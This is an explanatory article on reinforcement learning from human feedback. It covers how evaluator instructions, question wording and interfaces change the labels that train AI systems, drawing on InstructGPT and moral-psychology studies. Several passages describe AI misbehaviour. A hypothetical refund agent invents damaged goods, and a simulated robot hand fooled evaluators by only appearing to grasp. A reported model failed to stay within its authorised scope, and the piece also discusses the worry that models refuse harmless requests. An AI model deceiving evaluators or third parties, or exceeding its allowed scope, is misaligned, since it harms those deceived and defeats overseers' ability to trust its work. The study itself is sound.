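# Human feedback as a training signal: how instructions and interfaces change judgements of acceptable action

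## What does a human evaluator's judgement do in training?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Developers use it when they cannot write a formula for the behaviour they want. They ask people, known as evaluators, annotators or labellers, which of two outputs is better, or whether a single output is good. Software converts the answers into a numerical reward signal, and training pushes the system towards behaviour that produces a higher reward. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used the method in 2017 to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents, and OpenAI later applied it to the language models that its chat assistants were developed from.

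Evaluators' answers depend on the instructions and interface as well as the behaviour being judged. A person may approve of an action when asked whether it worked, but reject the same action when asked whether the system was entitled to take it. Written instructions set what evaluators judge and by what standard. The interface, meaning everything evaluators see and can press, determines which facts they have and which answers they can give. The training algorithm receives only the answers, so a change in wording or layout that alters them also alters the trained system.

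### From a click to a changed system

The early robot experiments are the simplest example. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an evaluator watched two one- to two-second clips of an agent's behaviour, then chose one or marked them as equally good or impossible to compare. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a short account of the same work, describes how a simulated figure learned to do a backflip this way. The agent began by moving at random. From time to time, a person picked whichever of two clips looked more like a backflip. A second program searched for the scoring rule that best explained those picks, and the agent practised against that rule. The person then judged new pairs, mostly those where the program's predictions were least certain. Learning the backflip took about 900 judgements, less than an hour of the evaluator's time, and about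 70 hours of simulated practice.

That gap between one hour and seventy is the reason for the second program, the reward model. It learns to predict what evaluators would choose, and its predictions replace their choices for nearly all of training.

With language models the steps are much the same. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers for OpenAI's GPT-3 model to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The ranking step used about 33,000 prompts. The team used the comparisons to train a reward model to give any answer a single score. In the last step, the language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers,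 and an optimisation algorithm adjusted the language model to raise the scores. This step used no human labels (a label is one recorded judgement by one evaluator), so if the reward model's scores didn't reflect what the contractors cared about, nobody was checking individual answers to correct the error. The team could collect new comparisons on the improved model and repeat the cycle, though most of its comparisons came from the earlier, imitation-trained models.

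The link between a choice and a score is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of two outputs, A and B, and exp is the exponential function. The probability that an evaluator picks A over B depends only on A's score minus B's. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if A leads by one point and 88% if A leads by two, and falls to 27% if A trails by one. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. The formula can also be used to estimate scores from votes. If 80 out of 100 evaluators choose B over A, the gap that fits is the natural logarithm of 80/20, or about 1.39 points in B's favour. *RENEW* (2026) still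 uses the same formula, but to repair a learned simulation of an environment rather than to set a system's goals.

Developers train the reward model by adjusting its scores to make people's choices as probable as possible under the model. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the evaluator's choice. When the model scores A one point above B, the penalty is 0.31 if the evaluator picks A and 1.31 if the evaluator picks B. Picking B also pushes the two scores almost three times as hard. An "equally good" answer draws the scores together. In the 2017 experiments, pairs that the evaluator could not compare were left out of the data.

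Only differences between scores enter the formula, so the scores have no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues set one by shifting the scale so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero. A high score therefore doesn't mean that an output is acceptable. The same is true of the labels. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong.

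The last step can also magnify a majority, turning a mild preference among evaluators into something close to a fixed habit in the system. The objective that Ouyang and colleagues used takes the reward model's score and subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the imitation-trained model, with a weight, β, that sets the size of the penalty. If a system starts out equally likely to choose action A or action B, and the reward model has fitted the evaluators' votes exactly, the choice probabilities that maximise this objective favour B over A at the evaluators' odds raised to the power 1/β. With β at 1, the system would choose B as often as its evaluators do, but with β at 0.1, a majority of 56 to 44 for B would become odds of about eleven to one. This figure is illustrative rather than measured, because actual training stops short of the optimum and reward models make mistakes (those in the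 2022 study correctly predicted the choices of labellers outside their training data 69.6% of the time).

### The refund

Suppose a customer asks an AI agent, a system that can send messages and fill in forms on its own, to get a refund from a shop for goods that arrived in good condition. The agent can do one of three things.

| Action | What the agent does | Does the customer get the refund? | Permissible? |
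|---|---|---|---|
| A | States the true facts | Sometimes | Yes |
| B | Invents a story about damaged goods | Usually | No |
| C | Nothing | Never | Yes |

Effectiveness is how well an action achieves its task. Permissibility is whether the agent may take the action at all, whatever the action achieves. B comes first on effectiveness and fails on permissibility. C is the reverse, useless and harmless to the shop. (One could argue that an agent which ignores its own customer has wronged the customer, but that is a complaint about neglect, and it would be odd to file it together with fraud.)

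Now suppose the evaluator has only a single button, marked "good", and the agent has taken action B and obtained the refund. An evaluator who presses the button may mean that the agent did its job, or that a white lie to a large retailer is fine, or may not have noticed that the story was false. An evaluator who doesn't press it probably objects to the lie. But the same evaluator wouldn't press it for C either, because C got nothing done, so B and C receive the same label for unrelated reasons. If the evaluator judges by results, A also loses its "good" whenever the shop refuses the refund. The developer can't tell from these labels whether training should make B more common.

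Lambert lists similar buttons, thumbs up and thumbs down, among the most common ways of collecting feedback on deployed models, and describes how developers can turn ratings of single outputs into comparisons by pairing a highly rated output with a lower-rated one. If an evaluator pressed "good" for B but not for a failed attempt at A, the pair would then enter the Bradley–Terry formula as "B preferred to A", without the evaluator's reason.

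Suppose evaluators who take "good" to mean "effective" favour B over A 80% of the time, and those who take it to mean "permissible" favour B 20% of the time. The reward model would score B 1.39 points above A if everyone used the first reading, and 1.39 points below if everyone used the second. If the pool is split evenly between the two readings, the votes tie and the reward model scores honesty and fabrication as equals, a view neither group holds. If the split is 60–40 in favour of "effective", B gets 56% of the votes, the same majority that optimisation could turn into eleven to one. B gains this majority because a few more evaluators read "good" as "effective", not because any of them changed their mind about lying. Hiring more evaluators from the same pool would not help, since it would only estimate the 56% more precisely.

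Asking an evaluator to compare options instead of labelling one "good" leaves the same ambiguity and makes the judgement depend on which options are shown. An evaluator who is thinking about the customer's refund and sees B beside C will pick B. The reward model then learns to score B above C, which is defensible as a ranking of those two, but the evaluator was never shown the honest alternative.

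The evaluator may also lack the fact that distinguishes A from B. If the screen shows only the shop's confirmation of the refund, the two look identical. OpenAI encountered a similar problem in 2017, when a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. The evaluators conscientiously judged whether the robot was grasping the object, but the camera view misled them.

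Developers have long collected some information on permissibility. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank outputs and answer yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it was inappropriate for a customer assistant, but they trained the reward model on the rankings. Earlier in the project they had also asked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. Judging B in the refund example is difficult for the same reason, because the evaluator has to know whether the goods were damaged and possibly what the customer had authorised the agent to say.

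The distinction between effectiveness and permissibility has practical consequences for current systems. Sriram, Basil and Bueno Rebolledo reported for Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns* that in September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal tests. The model had improved on "laziness" but did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, so it had become more effective but fell short on permissibility. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI had yet to investigate the cause, so the case is not evidence that human feedback produced this result.

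### Four ways for the answer to change

People who complain that human feedback is inconsistent may have any of four things in mind, and the remedies differ.

The same evaluator may mark action B acceptable on Monday and unacceptable the following week, with the same instructions and the same screen. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often have no settled opinion and put an answer together on the spot from whatever cues are at hand. If they are right, a changed answer is often not a mistake, and asking again produces another improvised answer that is no closer to the evaluator's real view than the first.

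People may also disagree under identical conditions. For example, one person may regard a false claim against a big retailer as trivial, while another regards it as fraud. In the 2022 study, the contractors who produced the training data agreed 72.6% of the time, and a separate group, whose labels the team did not train on, agreed 77.3% of the time. Guessing between two answers would give about 50% agreement. Some of the disagreement presumably reflects different values, but some may come from people who share the same values and understood the question differently, and an agreement rate doesn't show how much comes from each. Ghafouri and colleagues also count such differences in understanding among the familiar failures of surveys.

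The same evaluator may also choose differently under different instructions. They may well pick B when asked which action serves the customer better, but A when asked which action a company should let its agent take. Ouyang and colleagues made roughly this kind of switch within a single project. They prioritised helpfulness to the user for the training data, then told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. An evaluator who follows both sets of instructions has not contradicted themselves, since they answered two different questions. But a developer creates a problem by storing both answers in one column headed "preferred" and training on them as if they answered the same question.

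The same person with the same instructions may also judge differently when the interface changes. An evaluator who reads only a summary of the agent's exchange with the shop may miss the invented damage that the full exchange shows. For the robot hand, OpenAI kept the question the same but added thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth. The answer format matters too. Lambert describes early work at Anthropic in which evaluators marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which ruled out ties. Before training the reward model, the developers reduced each mark to a choice of one answer over the other, so a weak preference counted the same as a strong one. Lambert also calls interface design more art than science, because researchers have not studied well how small changes affect users.

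Some of these inconsistencies are easier to detect than others. A developer can find an evaluator who gives inconsistent answers by repeating a question, and can find disagreement between evaluators by asking a second person. The Bradley–Terry formula can represent both, since a divided vote produces scores that are close together. The effect of an instruction or screen that every evaluator shares is harder to detect, because it can shift all their judgements in the same direction while their agreement stays the same or rises. A developer can see this effect only by running the same task again with different wording or a different layout.

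Outsiders can seldom make that check. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes the choices developers make when collecting labels, including who the annotators are, which criteria they apply, how the instructions are worded, what format the answers take and how the results are combined. It finds that developers make these choices very differently, and that their technical reports often justify them only in part or not at all. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and the balance between human judgements and those of other AI systems is unknown for the latest models.

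## Does the wording of the question change what people call acceptable?

Wording does change people's judgements, but how much depends on which words change. People answer almost the same way whether they are asked if an act was "inappropriate" or "wrong". Their answers can differ a lot when they are asked whether a skirt is short instead of whether it breaks a rule against short skirts, even though the answer about the rule ought to follow from the answer about length.

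### Facts and violations

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested the skirt case and others like it. They wrote four fictional codes: a dress code for an office or school, a policy for school meals, a code for dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for comments on an online forum. Each code banned three features, and any one of them counted as a violation. A dog broke the apartment building's code, for example, if it was large, poorly groomed or aggressive-looking. The team gathered 2,000 photographs or comments for each code and recruited people to label them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

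One group answered three yes-or-no factual questions about each item, such as whether a dog was large, without seeing the rule. The researchers then derived the verdict, counting any yes as a violation. The other group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked which features justified their answer. Twenty people from each group labelled each item, giving 40,000 verdicts per group for each code. The groups ranged from 241 to 601 people, and nobody served in both groups for the same code.

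For all four codes, the verdicts the researchers computed from factual answers contained more violations than the other group's verdicts. The two sets would have matched if people applied rules mechanically. The average excess was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Ignoring direction, the average gap was only a little larger, at about 10 points for clothing and comments and up to 20 for meals and dogs, so the differences were mostly in the same direction.

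More of the disagreement came from arguable items, such as whether a meal's sugar content is "high", than from clear ones, such as a man in a suit. The two groups differed by a statistically significant margin on 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals. Among meals that had divided the factual group (at least 20% disagreement), the figure was 63%. The researchers chose items in which at least one banned feature was arguably present, so the percentages would probably be lower for an ordinary stream of photographs.

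They then trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them on new items, using the rule-readers' verdicts as the correct answers. Classifiers trained on the factual labels were less accurate and flagged more items that the rule-readers had judged acceptable. On average, the loss of accuracy matched the loss from adding 20–40% noise to the training labels or discarding 50–95% of the data. For forum comments, where results varied a good deal between training runs, moving to a larger language model improved accuracy by 2.1%, while training the smaller model on verdicts instead of factual labels improved it by 5.5%.

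This result was partly inevitable, because a classifier trained on verdicts has an advantage when it is tested against verdicts. The ranking would presumably reverse if the test used factual labels as the correct answers. The experiment therefore can't prove that verdicts are the better labels, but it does show how much performance a developer could lose by collecting factual labels for a system that will have to give verdicts. The classifiers were not reward models, but a reward model also learns to reproduce evaluators' answers, so there is no obvious reason the problem wouldn't affect it too.

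### Why the verdict can't be calculated from the facts

People's answer to "is this dog large?" changes once they know that a code bans large dogs. That can alter the result when their answer is used to work out whether the dog breaks the code. For 11 of the 12 features across the four codes, fewer people in the rule-reading group said that the feature was present.

The if-then step can then enlarge a small difference. Suppose 20% of people in the factual group say yes to each of three features, independently, and 15% do so in the rule-reading group. The chance of at least one yes is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, in the first group and 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%, in the second. A gap of five points on each feature has become a gap of ten points in the verdict. (The figures are invented, and real answers about the same photograph are unlikely to be independent.)

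Why would the answers shift at all? Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that the two mistakes carry different costs. A person who wrongly calls a skirt short has misdescribed a skirt, but a person who wrongly reports a violation may have harmed someone. Decision theory gives a simple version of this idea. An evaluator who wants to keep expected costs down should report a violation only when

p > F / (F + M)

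where p is the evaluator's confidence that the feature is present, F is the cost of a false accusation and M is the cost of a missed violation. With equal costs the threshold is 50%. If a false accusation is three times as costly, it rises to 75%. An evaluator who is 60% sure that a skirt counts as short would then answer "yes, it's short" to one question and "no, it doesn't break the rule" to the other, without having changed their mind about the skirt. And since the rule-readers marked features as reasons for a verdict, someone who had let the outfit pass could hardly mark "short skirt" as well.

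This explanation is a plausible guess, because the experiment did not test it directly. The researchers did test some more ordinary explanations. One was that the factual group lacked context, since an outfit that shows a lot of skin for an office may not for a party. A third group therefore answered the factual questions after reading what the judgement was for, such as whether the clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". The verdicts computed from their answers still differed on average from those of the people who had read the rule. For meals and dogs, the added context made no significant difference to the factual answers. For comments, it increased the share of items with a significant gap from about 4% to 10%. In smaller checks, neither asking about compliance instead of violation nor asking for reasons before the verdict had a significant effect.

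The size of the excess differed between codes by a factor of two or more, and the excess persisted across a range of plausible voting thresholds. A developer who kept the factual questions therefore couldn't rely on a single correction for every code, such as requiring more yes votes before declaring a violation. Correcting for the excess under a new rule would require a sample of direct verdicts on that rule. It may then be simpler to train on verdicts, or at least to test on them, which is the minimum that Balagopalan and colleagues recommend to anyone using such a model.

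Someone who thinks that rule-readers are too lenient could still defend the calculated verdict by arguing that a dog is either large or it isn't, and that a building's tenants deserve the rule as written. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open which procedure is correct when the facts are ambiguous, and note that juries usually announce a verdict without first reporting their findings of fact. The case for the checklist seems strongest where the features are precisely defined, such as a weight limit in kilograms. With words like "high", "large" and "aggressive", much of the judgement is deciding what the word should cover for a particular purpose, and the factual question leaves that purpose out.

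### Wrong, forbidden, blameworthy

A developer who does ask for a verdict still has to choose a word for it. Moral psychologists have the same problem when they want to compare results, because some ask participants whether an act was wrong and others ask whether it was forbidden or who deserves blame.

O’Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, gave 740 people in the United States 15 short stories about morally doubtful behaviour, including lying, keeping a lost wallet, and turning a runaway train onto one person to save several. Each participant rated all the stories using one of four adjectives, "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree that the adjective applied) to 9 (strongly agree), the averages were 5.81 for "wrong", 5.80 for "inappropriate", 5.59 for "forbidden" and 5.45 for "blameworthy".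 The choice of adjective accounted for about 2% of the variation in ratings (a generalised eta-squared of 0.019), less than the order of the stories did. Adding "morally" before the adjective made people slightly more accepting.

The effects were concentrated in a few kinds of story. For disgusting eating habits, ratings averaged 4.00 for "wrong" and 3.41 for "forbidden". For stories about deceit, the closest to a made-up refund claim, O'Hara and colleagues found no evidence that the adjective mattered. They also point out that where the adjective did make a difference, the averages stayed on the same side of the scale's midpoint, so people condemned an act more or less strongly but did not switch to accepting it. They concluded that researchers can legitimately compare studies that use different terms, but they concede that having each person judge such varied stories in a largely fixed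 order may have hidden some effects.

Whether a small shift in ratings matters for training depends on the feedback format. If "forbidden" lowers every rating by the same amount, comparisons don't change, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gaps between ratings. But an evaluator who marks single actions "acceptable" or "unacceptable" has a cut-off, and a shift of a fraction of a point will move some borderline actions across it. Comparisons are affected when a word changes the order of two actions or the distance between them, and an average across 15 stories can't show whether this happens.

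Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It's not right but it's permitted*, objected that a small effect can still be meaningful. They also noticed that O'Hara and colleagues had found differences for disgusting and victimless acts, which have no clear legal consequences. People may have been answering partly from what they thought the law was, and some words might prompt this more than others. To test this, Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal gave each of 660 people three versions of one dilemma, in which a character could commit a lesser wrong to prevent a greater harm. The act was legal in one version, carried a four-year jail sentence in another, and had no stated legal status in the third. Everyone judged the act in six ways, including whether it was wrong, blameworthy, impermissible and unacceptable.

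On a seven-point scale where higher numbers meant stronger condemnation, the average rating was 3.35 when the act was legal, 3.90 when the story did not mention the law, and 4.37 when the act was illegal. Legal status affected ratings for every term, but it affected "impermissible" most, accounting for about 3.1% of the variation in ratings, against 1.5–1.8% for each of the others. This modest difference disappeared when the researchers analysed the data by dilemma instead of by participant, so it may depend on the particular stories.

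The title promises more than the experiment delivers. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal don't report any act that people rated as wrong and yet permitted. What they have is evidence that a stated law affects answers about permission somewhat more than answers about wrongness. (Readers who go to the paper should also know that it describes the next study's main result backwards.)

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) found the clearest split between moral terms. It varied whether a character believed her action would cause harm, whether she wanted it to, and whether harm occurred. In one story, Jenny is welding metal that her partner is holding. She does or doesn't think the heat will burn the partner's hand, she does or doesn't want it to, and the hand does or doesn't get burned. The study used eight such settings, each in all eight combinations of the three factors. Separate groups of 160 volunteers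 rated how wrong the behaviour was, where it fell between "permissible" and "forbidden", how much blame the character deserved, or how much punishment she deserved. The table gives the share of the variation in the stories' average ratings that each factor explained.

| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
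| How much blame? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Judgements of wrongness and permissibility were nearly identical. Both depended on what Jenny thought she was doing and hardly at all on whether the hand got burned, while judgements of blame and punishment depended on both her beliefs and the outcome. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research since then, still describes the division in much the same way.

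O'Hara and colleagues found small differences between words and Cushman found a large one because they were looking for different things. Averaged over many stories, people judge acts about equally severely whether they are asked how "wrong" or how "blameworthy" the acts are. Their answers differ when someone intends harm but causes none, or causes harm without meaning to.

### Inconsistent, or answering a different question?

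These results may show that people have a single opinion of an act but report it inconsistently when the wording changes. If so, a better procedure might reduce the inconsistency. Alternatively, people may be answering different questions, each correctly, in which case the developer has to choose which question to train on.

If the two questions differ in meaning, people's answers should shift in a way that fits that difference, and a person who sees both questions together should stand by both answers. If people are inconsistent, they should give different answers to questions that mean the same thing, or to the same question when nothing relevant has changed, and they should want to revise one answer when they see the two together.

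Cushman's table fits well with the idea that participants were answering different questions. "Wrong" and "forbidden" produced almost the same profile, despite their different response scales. So did "blame" and "punishment", at least in the weight participants gave to outcomes. If participants had merely been reacting to the sound of a word, it would be a strange coincidence for the four words to fall into two sensible pairs. A person can also consistently say that two drunk drivers behaved equally badly while holding the one who hit a child responsible for a death.

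Other evidence points to plain inconsistency. O'Hara and colleagues cite a 1999 meta-analysis by Holleman, which found that people are reluctant to "forbid" things that they will readily "not allow", although the two are logically equivalent. In people's defence, "forbid" sounds like an active intervention, but a developer who asked half the evaluators "Should the agent be allowed to do this?" and the other half "Should we forbid the agent to do this?" could end up with two different policies without expecting to.

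The judgements in Cushman's last experiment are even harder to defend. Participants imagined themselves on a jury. An athlete had tried to kill his rival by sprinkling poppy seeds on the rival's salad, wrongly believing that the rival was fatally allergic to them. In one version the rival was fine. In the other he died because the salad already contained hazelnuts, which the athlete had not put there. With 200 people per version, 19.5% gave the athlete no prison time when the rival lived and 34.5% when the rival died. In a second sample, the figures were 16% and 45%. The athlete's action and intention were the same in both versions, and the poppy seeds hurt no one in either. Cushman's explanation is that people look for the cause of a death, and once they identify the hazelnuts they may never consider the attempted murder. The result comes from a single pair of stories, and he calls for a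 replication with new ones.

The most direct test is to have the same person judge both cases. In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery (2019) wrote two stories about a mother who leaves her two-year-old beside a full bath for five minutes to answer the phone. In one the child drowns, and in the other he is still standing by the tub when she returns. When 196 people each read only one story, those who read about the drowning judged the mother more harshly on all four of Cushman's questions, including whether leaving the child was permissible. But when 95 people rated both stories together, the vast majority gave the two mothers the same ratings for wrongness, blame and permissibility. Punishment ratings still depended more on the outcome than the other three did.

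This complicates Cushman's result, since the outcome affected even permissibility judgements when people saw only one case. It also suggests that many people don't endorse the difference once they notice it. In *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction*, a later set of experiments on people who begin a crime and then abandon it, the effect of outcome on blame similarly fell by about half when participants judged both cases, but its effect on punishment remained. Some of this agreement may come from a wish to look consistent, because two nearly identical stories on one screen make the purpose of the experiment fairly obvious. Still, an experiment that gives each person only one version can't settle the matter by itself. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong make this argument about research on moral framing generally in *Moral framing effects within subjects*.

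Outcomes can also influence people without any mistake on their part. If a child drowns, that is some evidence that leaving him was riskier than it looked. Kneer and Machery traced the effect in their one-story experiments to this change in perceived risk. People who knew about the death thought an accident had been more probable, and so thought the mother more negligent. Nobes et al. (2023) also found that outcomes affect blame and wrongness mainly through perceived negligence, while outcomes also affect punishment directly. They leave open whether people are updating sensibly or showing hindsight bias, the tendency to think that whatever happened was likely all along. It could be either, depending on how much the evaluator already knew about the risk. When the screen gives the exact risk, the outcome adds no information about it and should not change the answer.

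The evidence suggests that judgements of wrongness and punishment differ because they answer different questions, since the gap remains when people can compare the cases. When the question stays the same and only luck changes, people seem to be judging inconsistently. Judgements of blame fall somewhere between these two patterns. Kupfer and colleagues add another example of inconsistency. People doing a distracting task can still tell an accident from a deliberate act, but they judge the accident more harshly than they otherwise would.

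The skirts and dogs are harder to place. Balagopalan and colleagues never asked the same person both questions, so nobody knows whether someone who had called a dog large would go on to say that it didn't break the rule against large dogs, or would laugh and correct one of the answers. On the threshold account they could defend both. I suspect many would

 do so for a spaniel and few for a Great Dane.

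### The refund, asked three ways

In the refund example, action B was the agent's invented story about damaged goods. The table shows the answers we would expect from a careful evaluator who can see the whole exchange, including the customer's message that the goods arrived in good condition. Nobody has run this as an experiment.

| Question | If the shop pays | If the shop refuses | What the evaluator needs to know |
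|---|---|---|---|
| Did it work? | Yes | No | Whether the refund arrived |
| Was it wrong? | Yes | Yes | Whether the agent had been told the goods were fine |
| Was it allowed? | No | No | Which rules applied to the agent |

An evaluator who says that B worked and that B was wrong would have no reason to change either answer on seeing them side by side. But an evaluator who calls B wrong when the shop pays and acceptable when it refuses has judged the same lie, told with the same information, in two different ways. Unless the refusal revealed something new about the lie, the evaluator has let the result influence the answer to a question that wasn't about results.

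Asking about blame would make the result matter again. The refund that makes B a success for the customer is also the shop's loss, so if evaluators treat the agent as Cushman's participants treated Jenny, they will blame it more when the lie succeeds than when the shop sees through it. A system trained on those labels would get a better score for failed fraud than for successful fraud, the reverse of one trained on "Did it work?" Neither signal isolates the lie, but "Was it wrong?" comes closer, because the answer depends mostly on what the agent knew when it wrote the message.

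That assumes people judge software roughly as they judge other people. Participants in these moral psychology experiments judged human characters whose beliefs were stated in the story. Evaluators of an AI agent have to infer the equivalent from a transcript. Some may think that a program has no beliefs and so can't lie, and judge the visible outcome instead.

A developer might try to avoid moral words by asking, "Does the message contain a false statement?" For B the answer is yes, and B would break a rule against false statements under either wording. But if an agent described a scuffed box as "damaged packaging", the pattern that Balagopalan and colleagues found suggests that more evaluators would tick "false statement" than would say the agent had broken a rule against making false statements. A system trained on the ticks might learn to avoid descriptions that most people would accept,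 and become less useful to customers with a fair complaint.

"Was it allowed?" doesn't specify whose permission counts. Cushman's participants had no rulebook and treated "permissible" as almost a synonym for "not wrong". Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal's participants, once they knew the law, gave it a little more weight under "impermissible" than under the other terms. If the customer had told the agent to say whatever it took, one evaluator could answer that B was allowed because the customer had authorised it, and another that it wasn't because the law prohibits fraud. Both would be right about the permission they had in mind, but neither could tell from the question alone which one the developer meant.

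## What do written instructions and the stated purpose change?

Instructions can settle what a question leaves open, such as whose permission "allowed" refers to. A developer can ask evaluators to apply a rulebook or to give their own opinions. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call the first approach prescriptive and the second descriptive. A social media company that wants software to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher who wants to know how people differ over hate speech needs descriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues don't think either approach is better in general, but they criticise developers who never choose between them and end up with labels that neither record people's opinions nor follow one standard consistently.

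It is easy to write instructions that accidentally mix fixed rules with the evaluator's own judgement. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 11 datasets of hateful or abusive language and could not clearly classify two of them as prescriptive, where evaluators apply set rules, or descriptive, where they give their own views. One of the two had 11 detailed criteria, which looks prescriptive, but one criterion was whether a post used a "problematic" hashtag, which evaluators had to decide for themselves.

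To show how much the choice matters, they randomly assigned 60 people in the UK to three groups of 20 and asked everyone to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | A request for their own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
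| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | A one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects agreement for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when people agree no more often than expected by chance. The correction for chance is large here because one of the two labels was much more common than the other. The descriptive group's figures imply a chance agreement of about 67%, so its actual agreement of 74% was only a little better than chance.

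The control group is the most informative of the three. Its members had the prescriptive question and a one-sentence definition of hate speech (abusive, and aimed at a protected group or at someone for belonging to one). They agreed with each other no more than the people giving personal opinions did, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. The detailed guidelines therefore accounted for the difference in agreement. Asking people to apply a standard that short apparently does little, because they fill the gaps with their own views.

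The gain would probably be smaller on ordinary posts, because Röttger and colleagues picked posts that had split an earlier panel of three annotators, which left plenty of room for improvement. Agreement also can't show that a standard is good, since 20 people who carefully follow a bad guideline will agree too. No guideline covers everything. Facebook's moderators had about 300 pages of guidelines by 2021, and Röttger and colleagues expect any set to leave some gaps, which evaluators can fill only with personal judgement.

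### What OpenAI told its labellers in 2022

Ouyang and colleagues published long excerpts from the instructions they gave evaluators for InstructGPT, a set of models trained from GPT-3. The excerpts show what a real set of instructions looks like and how much can depend on one line, though they are now historical and aren't a guide to what laboratories tell evaluators today.

For the final evaluation, Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to check that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, and defined each word with examples. Being helpful included answering the question a user meant to ask, and being harmless included not promoting illegal activity. When the criteria conflicted, labellers were to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks. They were to prefer the more helpful output only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not meant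 for a high-stakes area such as medical advice or loan applications. In borderline cases, they were to imagine being the user and ask which output they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

Under these rules, labellers should prefer the honest action (A) to the one that invents damage (B) in the refund example. B may be much more helpful, but it is far more than slightly untruthful, so the exception doesn't apply. A labeller who skipped to the borderline question might still choose B, because that question puts them in the customer's place and leaves out the shop.

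The training labels had put helpfulness first, although Ouyang and colleagues wrote that truthfulness and harmlessness were "what we really care about". Putting those first in training would have meant deciding when a model should refuse a request, which they left for later. They worried that the right level of caution varies between applications, and that a model taught to refuse might also refuse harmless requests.

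The finished models did behave like systems that people had rewarded for following instructions. When the researchers explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. Ouyang and colleagues thought that the models' greatest limitation was perhaps their tendency to follow a user's instruction even where this could cause real harm. The helpfulness-first labels may explain this tendency, but other parts of training could have contributed, and the researchers called for more study of how different instructions affect labels and models. OpenAI did more safety work on its next major model, but the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) still describes the results as limited and "brittle in some cases".

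The InstructGPT researchers were more willing to trace a smaller fault to a specific instruction. They had told labellers to reward epistemic humility, or admitting uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT listed the many factors involved and replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately, although the pumpkin would probably explode. The researchers suspected that labellers had followed the instruction by favouring answers that hedged, and that the reward model had learned this preference, but they did not test this. If they were right, the labellers were following their instructions, and more diligent labellers might have made the problem worse.

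Besides the instructions, the researchers' views reached the labels through hiring and later discussion. Candidates labelled outputs that the researchers had already labelled themselves. The researchers then checked whether candidates had flagged the same passages as sensitive and ranked outputs in a similar order, with a soft cut-off at 75% agreement. That level is demanding, since researchers in an earlier OpenAI project on summarising text agreed with one another about 73% of the time, although the task was different. The team also rated answers that candidates wrote to delicate prompts, and asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. Once hired, labellers could ask the researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

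The favourable results don't seem to depend on this selection, since a second group of labellers, whom the team had not screened, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. But most people could see that InstructGPT was better at following requests, so this agreement is weak evidence that unscreened labellers would have drawn the line on white lies in the same place. The training data would not have shown a difference either, because most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each to limit costs.

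### What general principles leave open

Even with a rule for resolving conflicts, like OpenAI's, someone still has to decide what counts as "slightly" less truthful. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call this latitude "alignment discretion". They compare evaluators to judges, who often have to decide how much weight to give each of several valid principles in a particular case. Precedent and review can gradually correct a judge's bad decision, but an evaluator's choice enters the training data without a reason attached, and a deployed model can repeat it across millions of conversations.

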